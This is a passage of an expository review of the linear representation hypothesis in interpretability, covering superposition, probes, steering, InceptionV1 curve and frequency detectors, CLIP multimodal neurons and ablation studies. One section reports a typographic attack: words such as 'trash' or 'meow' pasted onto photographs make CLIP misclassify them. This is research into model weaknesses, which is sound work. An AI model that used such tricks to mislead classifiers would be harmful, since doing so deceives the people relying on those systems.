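# Monosemantic neurons in vision models and reverse-engineered toy models as evidence for linear features

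## What a linear feature is and what would count as evidence for one

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in a space of internal activity. A feature might be the presence of a curve in an image or the sentiment of a sentence. The hypothesis matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a trained network carries out, because many of the field's tools search for directions and could miss features represented another way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis its usual wording. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers using the term by December 2025, up from five by the end of 2022.

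Two early lines of research are relevant to whether neural networks have linear features. In image-recognition networks, researchers found single neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a particular angle. Other researchers trained very small networks to do wrap-around arithmetic and then worked out the whole algorithm the networks had learned. How much evidence either finding provides for linear features depends on what "linear" means, and papers use the word in several senses.

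### The parts of a network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer is a list of neurons, and each neuron holds one number, called its activation. To compute an activation, the network multiplies the activations of the previous layer by numbers called weights, which are set during training, and adds up the results, usually with a constant called a bias. It then applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The most common one in this literature is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

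The activations of a layer with n neurons are n numbers, which together give a point in an n-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on reverse-engineering an image network, defines a direction in that space as a fixed weighted combination of the neurons. A single neuron is the direction along one axis.

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, its embedding. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers pass each token's vector separately through a layer of neurons. Both kinds of layer add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. In a toy case from Işık's Stanford lecture slides (2026), neurons in an MLP layer detect "Michael" and "Jordan" in the vector, and the layer adds a vector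 meaning "plays basketball". At the end, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities.

Single neurons are only worth inspecting in some parts of a model. In a ReLU layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the layer's axes special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate all its coordinates and undo the rotation in the weights that follow. The model would behave identically, but its individual coordinates would mean something else.

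### Features, neurons and superposition

A feature can be defined as a property of the input that the network computes and uses, but definitions differ. Olah and colleagues used the word for any single number computed from the input. Elhage and colleagues thought this was too permissive because it would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". They also did not want to require that humans understand every feature. They tentatively defined features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admitted that this is slightly circular. The definition assumes that single neurons can represent features, so that idea can hardly count as a discovery.

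A monosemantic neuron, which *Zoom In* calls "pure", responds to only one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is one in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Suppose a layer with two neurons carries two features, "wheel" and "fur". In network A, the wheel direction is (1, 0) and the fur direction is (0, 1), so an image with wheel strength 3 and fur strength 2 produces the activations 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2). The first neuron's activation equals the wheel strength regardless of the fur strength, so that neuron is monosemantic. In network B, the directions are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the same image produces (8, 5). Each neuron's activation now increases with both features, but the first activation minus the second still gives the wheel strength,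 3, and twice the second minus the first gives the fur strength, 2. The features are therefore as linear in B as in A. A monosemantic neuron is the special case in which a feature's direction lies along one neuron's axis and no other feature puts any weight on that neuron. Finding such a neuron is therefore evidence for a linear feature, but failing to find one is very weak evidence against.

Two neurons can represent two features without overlap. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

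Superposition works as long as features are rarely active together. When one feature is active at strength 1, measuring along the two neighbouring directions gives 0.31 and along the two far ones −0.81. A small negative bias and a ReLU turn all four false readings into zero. When two non-neighbouring features are active together, the reading is 0.62 for the absent feature between them and only 0.19 for each active one. A network that uses superposition will unavoidably have polysemantic neurons.

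### Five claims under one name

At least five separate claims go under the name of linearity.

| Claim | Content | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | A weighted sum of activations gives the feature's value | Train a linear probe (a linear classifier or regression) and try it on new inputs |
| Scaling | A stronger feature moves the activations further along one direction | Vary the feature's strength and follow the activations |
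| Addition | The activations are the sum of the vectors of all the features present | Rebuild activations from a list of feature vectors |
| Downstream reading | Later layers pick the feature up through their weights on its direction | Read those weights, or remove the direction and see what fails |
| Steering | Adding a vector along the direction changes behaviour as a change in the feature would | Add the vector and observe the output |

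Authors often state one sense of linearity and rely on another. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis as addition alone, with a network's hidden state equal to the sum of one vector per concept. Elhage and colleagues also included scaling, by multiplying each vector by the feature's strength. They counted linear readability by the next layer as a benefit of such representations.

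A layer can add its features perfectly and still have too few neurons for linear probes to recover them all. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied how many neurons a layer needs to hold m features when at most k are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If a linear probe has to recover every feature, they proved that the number must grow almost as k². Ignoring the logarithms, multiplying k by ten multiplies the neurons needed by ten with unrestricted decoding and by a hundred with linear probes.

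Garg and colleagues also separate the vector that a feature contributes from the vector that reads it out. In network B, the wheel feature contributes (2, 1), but the probe that recovers it is (1, −1). Measuring the wheel along its own direction would give 4.2 instead of 3, because the measurement also picks up some of the fur. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that the two vectors transform differently when one rewrites a network without changing what it computes. Doubling the first neuron's activation and halving the weights that read it turns the wheel vector into (4, 1) and its probe into (½, −1). This changes the angle between them but not the network's behaviour, so that angle is a poor basis for a conclusion. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, connected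 the probing and steering versions of the hypothesis mathematically by choosing a suitable way of measuring angles, but Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the last layer of a model.

The most important distinction when weighing experiments is between information that a probe can decode from a model and information that the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, lists the ways a successful probe can mislead: it may pick up something correlated with the property, later layers may not use what it reads, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear maps could recover which category a word belongs to in all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions found only weakly controlled the model's predictions. In an image model that counts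 objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that middle-layer vectors at the objects' positions influenced the answer although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from vectors that no longer influenced the answer.

Steering is not a substitute for decoding either. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested six language models on 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym. For each of the 72 pairs of model and task, Nadaf computed the average difference between activations with and without worked examples in the prompt, then added that difference to the activations on new prompts. In 10 pairs, this made the model perform the task (at better than 10 percent accuracy) even though the model's own output weights, applied at each intermediate layer, could not recover the answer. In 3 pairs, the output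 weights recovered the answer but steering failed. A small nonlinear probe found the answer in five of the 10 pairs where only steering worked. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the added vector seems to carry the instruction while the decoder is used to recover the answer. Still, successful steering in these cases is little evidence of whether a linear readout would have worked.

### Strong and weak forms

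The hypothesis has a weak and a strong form, which differ in how many features they cover. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, drew this now common distinction in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). In the weak form, some or many of the features networks use are directions, while in the strong form, all or the vast majority are. Smith thought the weak form was well supported but the strong form was speculative, because successful examples, however many, don't show that the remaining features are of the same kind. Smith also distinguished both forms from the assumption that a person could understand each direction's meaning in isolation. A network might devote a direction to something like a program's loop counter, which would be linear but make no sense without the rest of the program.

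An advantage of the strong form is that counterexamples can count against it. As Lee and colleagues complain, the weak form is nearly impossible to refute this way, because a defender can reply that any feature found not to be a direction was never one of the "some".

Chris Olah, who worked on both *Zoom In* and *Toy Models*, revisited the definition of a linear feature in a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Olah conceded that the earlier definition had conflated two ideas, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and that a feature's intensity corresponds to scaling its vector. Olah considered mathematical linearity the deeper idea, because most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features need several dimensions, but if features do not add and scale, researchers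 must reconsider even how to think about weights. Olah also considered a third requirement, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but left it undecided.

### A number on a circle

Representing numbers on a circle shows that one-dimensionality and mathematical linearity are different properties. Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number p. On a clock, p is 12, and 9 + 5 = 2. It is convenient to represent each number as an angle, because adding numbers then means adding angles, and the wrapping happens automatically. Each number becomes a point with two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle. The frequency is how many times the numbers 0 to 11 go around the circle. At frequency 1, each step is 30 degrees. At frequency 5, each step is 150 degrees, so 0 and 1 are almost opposite each other, but all twelve numbers still have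 distinct positions. The cosine or sine of a number's angle at a given frequency is called a Fourier feature, and small networks trained on modular addition compute with these features.

Whether such a network represents numbers linearly depends on the quantity and the test. The cosine and sine are both linear features, since each has a fixed direction that gives its value. No single direction represents the number itself. At frequency 1, the weighted sum of cosine and sine that best estimates the number accounts for only 63 percent of the variance, giving 4.5 for both 0 and 5 and about 1.8 for both 2 and 3. Yet a linear classifier with twelve scores, each measured along the direction of one number's own point, picks the right number every time.

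As a result, authors classify the same circle differently. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in language models. They call these features irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits them into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split in this way, but the cosine and sine of a weekday's angle on the circle do not, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Lee and colleagues list the circles as counterexamples to the strong form. Yao and colleagues consider them compatible with linearity because a circle lies in a flat two-dimensional subspace, and Engels and colleagues agree that they are linear in that sense. The dispute is mostly about words, but irreducible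 features also pose a practical problem for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Engels and colleagues argue that a sparse autoencoder is likely to use many directions for one circle, and a researcher who inspects those directions one at a time could miss the circle.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the question of whether the hypothesis is true is not well posed, because a claim of linearity can be tested only after one specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. The feature's definition must include how to score errors and how much error to tolerate. One must also say whether the claim is that a linear map can recover the feature or that the model uses it, and establishing that the model uses it takes an intervention. Their best illustration is a language model trained on records of the board game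 Othello. Linear probes that used its activations to distinguish black pieces from white ones were 62 to 75 percent accurate. When the researchers redefined the feature as "my piece" or "the opponent's piece", accuracy rose to 99 percent. Since the model is part of the claim, support for linearity in one network does not guarantee it in another with different training data or a different architecture.

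## What single neurons in image networks respond to

During the 2010s, researchers disagreed about whether single neurons in image networks have recognisable meanings. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained networks to classify photographs by type of scene and found neurons that detected particular objects, although nobody had taught the networks about objects. Sceptics could point to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, in which Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) found that standard networks recognise objects mostly by surface texture. The network's top answer for a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin was "Indian elephant", at 64 percent. But that result concerns the network's final answer, and a network that answers by texture can still contain neurons that respond to shapes. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues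 described the dispute and thought it was hard to settle partly because people had no clear way to distinguish an object detector from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions in activation space, and that researchers can study them rigorously. In practice, the team mostly studied single neurons. After thousands of hours, they were convinced that the typical neuron is understandable, though in some cases another direction was the better unit.

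Olah and colleagues chose curve detectors as a test case. Almost everyone accepted that early layers detect edges, while many doubted that later neurons detect ears or faces, and curves lie in between. The team offered seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. For four of them, they recorded activations while varying the image. They optimised images to excite the neurons, collected photographs that excited them, drew artificial curves, and rotated photographs to see which neuron responded next. The other three arguments come from the weights. The team read a curve-detecting algorithm from the weights leading into the neurons, checked that later neurons use the curve detectors to detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals, and set weights by hand to imitate the curve detectors. None of the seven arguments is specific to curves, and the team meant them as a general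 toolkit.

### Curve detector 3b:379

InceptionV1 sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. It is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image and has a separate activation at each. Ten neurons in layer 3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. Training did not directly reward the network for detecting curves. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, and others on the team expected to understand these neurons in a week but spent months on them. They did most of the manual work on neuron 379, written 3b:379.

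The team wanted to show that curves themselves make the neuron fire (raise its activation above zero), rather than something that often accompanies curves. They also wanted to show that the neuron fires for curves of many sizes, colours and textures, that it has no second function, and that the ten neurons together cover every orientation.

Feature visualisation provides evidence about what causes a neuron to fire. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. For 3b:379 the result was always a curve, even when the team rewarded the procedure for producing varied images. Photographs alone would have left more doubt, because many of those that most excite 3b:379 show clocks, and someone who saw only the photographs might take it for a clock detector. In an optimised image, each pixel differs from the original noise only because the change made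 the neuron fire more strongly, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* explains for another family of neurons in the same network.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) showed that optimising an image to excite a neuron, without other constraints, mostly produces noisy patterns that never occur in real photographs. Researchers therefore have to constrain the images, which can make it unclear how much of the result comes from the constraint. A single optimised image can also mislead. For one neuron, it contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded to the top of a dog's head. A more varied set included images without eyes and suggested that it responded to fur texture instead. The photographs that excited the neuron broadly supported this, and one showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

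Across photographs, the value of neuron 3b:379 before the ReLU averages about −200 and is positive in only about 11 percent of cases. Positive activations become exponentially rarer as they get stronger. The strongest come from curves much like the optimised one, and weak ones come from curves that are too flat or slightly off-angle. Values near zero come mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation.

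Cammarata then hand-labelled over 800 images without seeing the activations, with a fixed number drawn from each activation range. The labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve". When the neuron fired strongly, the image was reliably a curve. At lower levels, it also fired for many images labelled "unrelated". The team visualised which earlier neurons had contributed to these activations, saw faint curves in many of the images, and suggested that the neuron was better at detecting curves than the human labeller. They may be right, but the visualisation uses the neuron's own inputs, so it is a less independent check than the blind labels.

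Low activations are hard to interpret because they are so common. Suppose the neuron fires strongly at one position in 10,000 and a labeller wrongly marks 1 percent of the rest as curves (both figures are invented). The labeller would then count about 100 false curves at low activations for every true one at high activations, and the neuron would seem to miss nearly every curve. The team therefore did not try to report what share of all curves the neuron detects.

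Instead, they weighted each level of activation by its size and by how often it occurs, which gives its contribution to the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of that output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They also argued that strong activations may matter more than this measure implies, since some later operations pass on only the largest value. Even so, much of the remaining 45 percent could reflect other functions. The evidence that 3b:379 has a single meaning is strong for high activations but considerably weaker for low ones.

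#### Rotated photographs and missing orientations

The team tested whether the ten neurons detect the same shape at different angles by rotating photographs that excited one of them. Its activation fell gradually on either side of the orientation that excited it most, and as it faded, the neuron with the next orientation began to fire. The family leaves two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations it covers. The team thought "double curve detectors", which respond to curves at two different orientations, help to fill these gaps.

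Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer and found directions for several of the missing orientations. One double curve detector broke down mainly into two single-curve features and a third that responded to both curves. The third weakened as Gorton increased the penalty that limits how many features are active at once, which suggests it was an artifact of the method. Some curve features in this layer are therefore directions that don't match any single neuron, so a researcher who inspected only neurons would miss them.

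Olah and colleagues also saw curve detectors in three other convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports features in an image transformer that each respond to curves at a specific angle and together cover the range of angles.

A curve neuron's activation drops when the line straightens or the curve rotates, so its axis is a linear feature only if the feature is "a curve at about this angle". Orientation itself is a position on a circle, like the numbers in modular addition, and it can't be read from any single curve neuron. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) searched for multi-dimensional blocks instead of single directions, and one block covered all the orientations. On this account, both the neurons and the sparse autoencoder's features are parts of one continuous structure.

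#### Drawn curves, angles and colours

Photographs are not labelled with the radius or angle of the curves in them, so the team drew its own curves. The best drawings raised the activation of neuron 3b:379 to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Neuron activations have much heavier tails than a bell curve, so this is less unusual than it sounds. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the neuron responded across a wide range of radii. It also responded partially to straight edges, which can be treated as curves of infinite radius, within a narrow band of orientations.

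A neuron that detects curves might respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. The neuron fired when either line ran along its preferred curve, and most strongly when the angle as a whole best matched that curve. The researchers then rounded the corner in steps, and the peak activation rose with each step. This is close to the scaling test of linearity, in which a stronger feature should produce a larger activation.

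The scaling is rough, though, because changes in angle or curvature that a person could barely see moved the activation by several standard deviations. The team called the detectors fragile and suspected that changing individual pixels would expose worse problems. A single activation is therefore an unreliable measure of how good a curve is, even if the neuron detects only curves. For unexplained reasons, the neurons also respond more strongly to curves with short lines sticking out at right angles, like the markings around a clock face. The team found the same pattern in curve detectors from many other networks.

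Naming a neuron can take some judgement. Neuron 406 in layer 4a looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so "tilted circle" is a better description.

### Neurons for people and concepts in CLIP

Some neurons respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and text. CLIP is an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions, using one network for images and another for text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in the last convolutional layer of the image network that responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costume, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to images of the word "spider". In contrast, a face neuron in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces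 but barely to drawings or text. The paper compares the CLIP neurons to cells that neuroscientists reported in the human brain in 2005, one of which responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

Goh and colleagues examined a Donald Trump neuron by labelling about 650 images without seeing the activations. Of the images that activated the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations, more than 90 percent related to Trump. The neuron also fired, more weakly, for people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, so Goh and colleagues thought of such neurons as something like topics. Whether this neuron is monosemantic depends on whether a person and that person's associates count as one feature, and the definition of a feature does not settle this.

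An East Africa neuron shows more clearly how the images that activate a neuron most strongly can misrepresent its usual behaviour. Its highest activations come mostly from flags, country names and other national associations, but its medium activations, which are much more common, seem to relate mostly to the ethnicity of the people in the picture.

Most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and Goh and colleagues found that combinations of neurons represent them instead. The same may be true of places. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information is represented by a direction or some more complicated structure. Goh and colleagues also trained a linear probe that used an average of three neurons for each ImageNet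 category. The correct category was among its top five predictions for 56.4 percent of images. This is poor for a classifier, but with 1,000 categories it is good evidence that weighted sums of very few neurons carry much of the relevant information.

#### Misleading the model with written words

Because so many of these neurons respond to text, Goh and colleagues suspected that writing on an object could change how CLIP classifies it. They pasted a word in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and classified the altered photographs with linear probes. The words below covered 7 to 8.5 percent of the pixels.

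| Pasted text | Category it was meant to produce | Share of images assigned to that category |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to particular text, which led them to "trash", "meow" and "$$$", strings that can cause the model to make mistakes when pasted onto images. One neuron, for instance, fires for piggy banks and also for the words "price" and "cheap". Recordings of single neurons led to correct predictions about the model's mistakes. The evidence that those neurons caused the mistakes is weaker, because the pasted text changes the activations of many neurons at once. The researchers also found "shark" by trying out category names, without consulting any neuron.

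They checked neurons for emotions more directly. From the weights, they calculated which image neurons contribute to the model's score for each emotion word. "Bored", for example, came out as roughly "relaxed" plus "grumpy". They then ran the image network on a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the top neuron in each sum, and confirmed that the corresponding word's score went up. This shows that the neurons can influence the output as expected, although the test concerns only the last layer, where little computation remains.

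### A neuron with unrelated meanings

In 2017, *Feature Visualization* presented 4e:55, an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars, as a sign that neurons might not be the right units for understanding networks. The neuron's optimised images include a coherent cat's head with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. This is evidence against a common factor, such as the partial resemblance between cat eyes and headlights. Goh and colleagues concluded that the neuron detects "cat or car". The example also gives some reassurance about 3b:379, because it shows that feature visualisation can expose a neuron's second meaning.

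A polysemantic neuron like 4e:55 is not evidence against linear features, but it makes the network harder to understand. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, that connection amounts to 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately.

CLIP also has polysemantic neurons, but their meanings often seem related by more than chance. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common beyond their spelling. Goh and colleagues did not rule out coincidence, but they also considered that such neurons might be left over from an early stage of training, when the model could not yet distinguish the words.

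### From selectivity to use

Recording can show which features a neuron is selective for, and optimised images can show what makes it fire. Like probes, neither method can show that the rest of the network uses the neuron to detect those features. Showing that requires an intervention, usually ablation.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, set single neurons to zero in several image networks and measured how much performance dropped. Neurons that responded mainly to one category of image were generally no more important than the others. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, they were less important, with a correlation of −0.43 between selectivity and importance. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons might be misleading. But they measured selectivity only for whole categories,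 and left open whether the result would also hold for features such as curves.

An average over all categories can also hide a large effect on a few. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a neuron selective for beds from a network that distinguishes 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. They confirmed that a neuron's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance to overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the damage to the worst-affected category fairly well.

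In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed neurons one at a time from the last convolutional layer of another place-recognition network. The four neurons, out of 512, whose removal most harmed the network's recognition of ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, where guessing would give 50. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5 percent, while keeping those 20 and removing the other 492 left it at 77.7. Bau and colleagues chose the neurons by their effect on accuracy, not by what they detect, so finding that they detect things common at ski resorts is fairly convincing evidence that the network uses these detectors.

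Well-studied neurons may also be unrepresentative. The first five layers of InceptionV1 contain 1,056 neurons, and researchers picked the ten in the curve family partly because curves are easy to draw and test. In the same layer as those ten, they found many neurons that they could not describe simply. For CLIP, Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons and judged 76 percent to be interpretable, 18 percent polysemantic with recognisable parts, and 6 percent uninterpretable. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64 to 88 percent, and this doesn't account for errors in judging what is interpretable.

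## Reading the weights that connect image neurons

A neuron might fire for something researchers did not try, however many images they show it. The weights leading from the pixels to the neuron leave less room for surprises, because they determine its activation for every possible image. But a weight is only a number linking two neurons, so researchers can't interpret it without knowing what those neurons detect. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared a network to a program with variables called "is_line" and "is_car" whose formulas are missing. Researchers can name the variables by testing what each neuron responds to, then read the formulas from the weights.

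Weights are a partly independent check on the idea that features are directions, because training sets them without reference to the labels that researchers later attach to neurons. If a neuron detects cars and earlier ones detect wheels, the weights between them should make sense as an algorithm for finding cars. There is no reason to expect this if the labels are wrong. The evidence is therefore how well the weights match what a person would expect from the labels. The fact that later layers combine earlier ones linearly is not evidence, since every neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer.

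The second of *Zoom In*'s three speculative claims is that features and the weights connecting them form circuits that researchers can study rigorously. Olah and colleagues pointed out that claims about circuits are easy to refute, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

### The curve circuit

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four successive layers. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the connections of the ten in the third of these layers, 3b, back to the input. The network's first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle. These feed into crude line detectors, which feed into better line detectors and early curve detectors. Those then feed into the curve detectors in 3b.

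In the last step, a neuron in 3b that detects an arch receives input from an early curve detector in 3a with the same orientation. Because the network is convolutional, the connection between them is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each position of the early detector relative to the later one. The positive weights form an arch, surrounded by weights that are slightly negative or zero. The 3b neuron therefore adds up evidence for small curves at each point along a larger one.

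Early detectors with other orientations follow the same pattern. One tilted slightly to the left has its largest weights on the side of the arch that tilts the same way, and one for the opposite curve, a bowl, has negative weights all along the arch. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found in *Curve Detectors* that curve detectors in 3a also fire weakly for curves rotated by 180 degrees, while those in 3b do not. The negative weights would explain this difference.

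For a 3b neuron with a different preferred orientation, the whole pattern of weights rotates by the corresponding angle. Olah and colleagues call such circuits equivariant. Coincidence is a poor explanation for the pattern, since the same arrangement would have to recur for each neuron in the family. The weights they show are slightly idealised. The network compresses the activations of 3a before applying the 5-by-5 grid, and the researchers multiplied the weights of these two steps together, ignoring the ReLU between them.

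#### Building the circuit by hand

To test their understanding, the researchers wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of a blank network without any training. According to Olah, it set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The researchers then showed drawn curves to this network and to InceptionV1. The handmade neurons' activations approximated those of InceptionV1's neurons across a range of radii and orientations.

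In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, a philosophical study of how to explain neural networks, Rabiza (2024) concludes from this match that the researchers correctly identified the organisation of the original circuit. I think that is mostly right, but the match alone cannot prove it.

The handmade neurons show that the described algorithm is enough to detect curves roughly as InceptionV1 does. Two networks with different weights can respond alike to drawn curves, so the trained neurons may do things that the handmade ones do not.

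The main reason for doubt is the large number of small weights. Olah and colleagues saw no sign that anything other than curves makes curve detectors fire, but they did not understand what many of the smaller weights were for. Such weights can add up, since a hundred weights of 0.01 have as much effect as one weight of 1 if the neurons behind them fire together.

Some of these weights may look meaningless only because researchers read them one neuron at a time. Gorton examined a second-layer neuron that earlier researchers could not categorise. A sparse autoencoder broke it down into brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. Like the weights of other polysemantic neurons, its weights could be unreadable even if each feature has its own direction.

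Reading the weights has also not settled why curve detectors prefer curves with short perpendicular lines. *Curve Detectors* lists several hypotheses. One is that many real curves have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel. Another is that the preference is a side effect of a convenient way to build the circuit.

### High-low frequency detectors

Fifteen neurons in layer 3a each fire when one side of their window contains fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurry (low spatial frequency). Researchers did not expect to find these neurons, whereas curves are an obvious thing for an image network to detect. The fifteen neurons are therefore a better test of whether researchers can read circuits they would not have guessed.

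In photographs, the frequency often changes where an object in focus meets a blurred background, as with the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. The neurons also fire for changes in frequency where no object ends. When researchers drew patterns with a different frequency on each side and rotated them, each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

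A network could build a high-low frequency detector from parts that already have an orientation, or by placing texture detectors that have no orientation side by side. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses the weights to test which it does. The strongest weights into each detector come from two groups of neurons in the previous layer, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse textures. If a detector prefers fine detail on the left, the fine-texture neurons excite it from the left and inhibit it from the right, while the coarse-texture neurons do the reverse. The same two groups feed all the detectors, in different spatial arrangements, which supports the second possibility.

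The researchers checked the grouping with matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights with a few components. Each component has a direction in the earlier layer and a map of where that direction excites or inhibits the detector. In the high-frequency direction, the five largest weights were 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55, so no single neuron dominates. When the researchers drew textures of a single frequency, activity along each direction depended on the frequency and hardly on the orientation.

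This is more informative about the linear representation hypothesis than another monosemantic neuron would be, because the circuit is simple when described with two directions that each span several neurons, and later neurons take those directions as input through their weights. InceptionV1's architecture may explain some of this simplicity, since it compresses activations between these two layers in a way that resembles the factorisation. However, the researchers found similar components in networks without that compression.

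In the next layer, 3b, the detectors mainly help to find the boundaries of objects. Eight of the 20 neurons with the largest overall weights from the family detect boundaries of some kind. One of them, 3b:345, detects vertical boundaries. It receives positive weights from detectors of a frequency change across a vertical line, whichever side has the finer detail, and also uses evidence from edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. For some other neurons, negative weights from the family help to check that a region continues without a break.

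Even these boundary neurons are not always the best units of analysis. The paper lists 3b:376 as an object boundary detector, but Gorton's sparse autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one, both with the same orientation.

### Dog heads facing left and right

About a hundred of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for recognising them. Olah and colleagues followed one circuit through four layers. In the first three, it has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Neurons in each pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the contrast. In the fourth layer, neurons receive positive weights from both pathways and respond to a dog's head facing either way.

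The positions of the weights matter too. A neuron that detects a head joined to a neck receives excitation from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. The network could have just detected eyes, a snout and fur in any arrangement, and the researchers were surprised that training had produced something more elaborate. They also noted that some connections bypass the two pathways, so the circuit is only part of how the network recognises dog heads.

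In the talk, Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is expected if the pathways are separate. It is also stronger evidence that the network uses the neuron than the weights alone, which show only how the neuron's activation could affect later layers.

### A car feature spread over dog neurons

In layer 4c, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of the image area it covers and wheels at the bottom. The weights into the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, instead of passing it to another car neuron.

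Olah and colleagues called this superposition. The network had already separated cars from dogs. Without the earlier car neuron, the mixed neurons in the next layer might just reflect a failure to tell the two apart. The car feature lies along one neuron's axis in one layer and along a direction across many neurons in the next. Later layers can still recover both features as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

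This is direct evidence that a trained network gives features overlapping directions, a pattern Elhage and colleagues later reproduced in their toy models. It is less direct evidence for the other half of the definition, that the network stores more features than it has neurons, because showing that would require counting the features in the layer, and this example covers only one car feature. The researchers' explanation, that the network does this to save neurons, is plausible.

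### The same features in other networks

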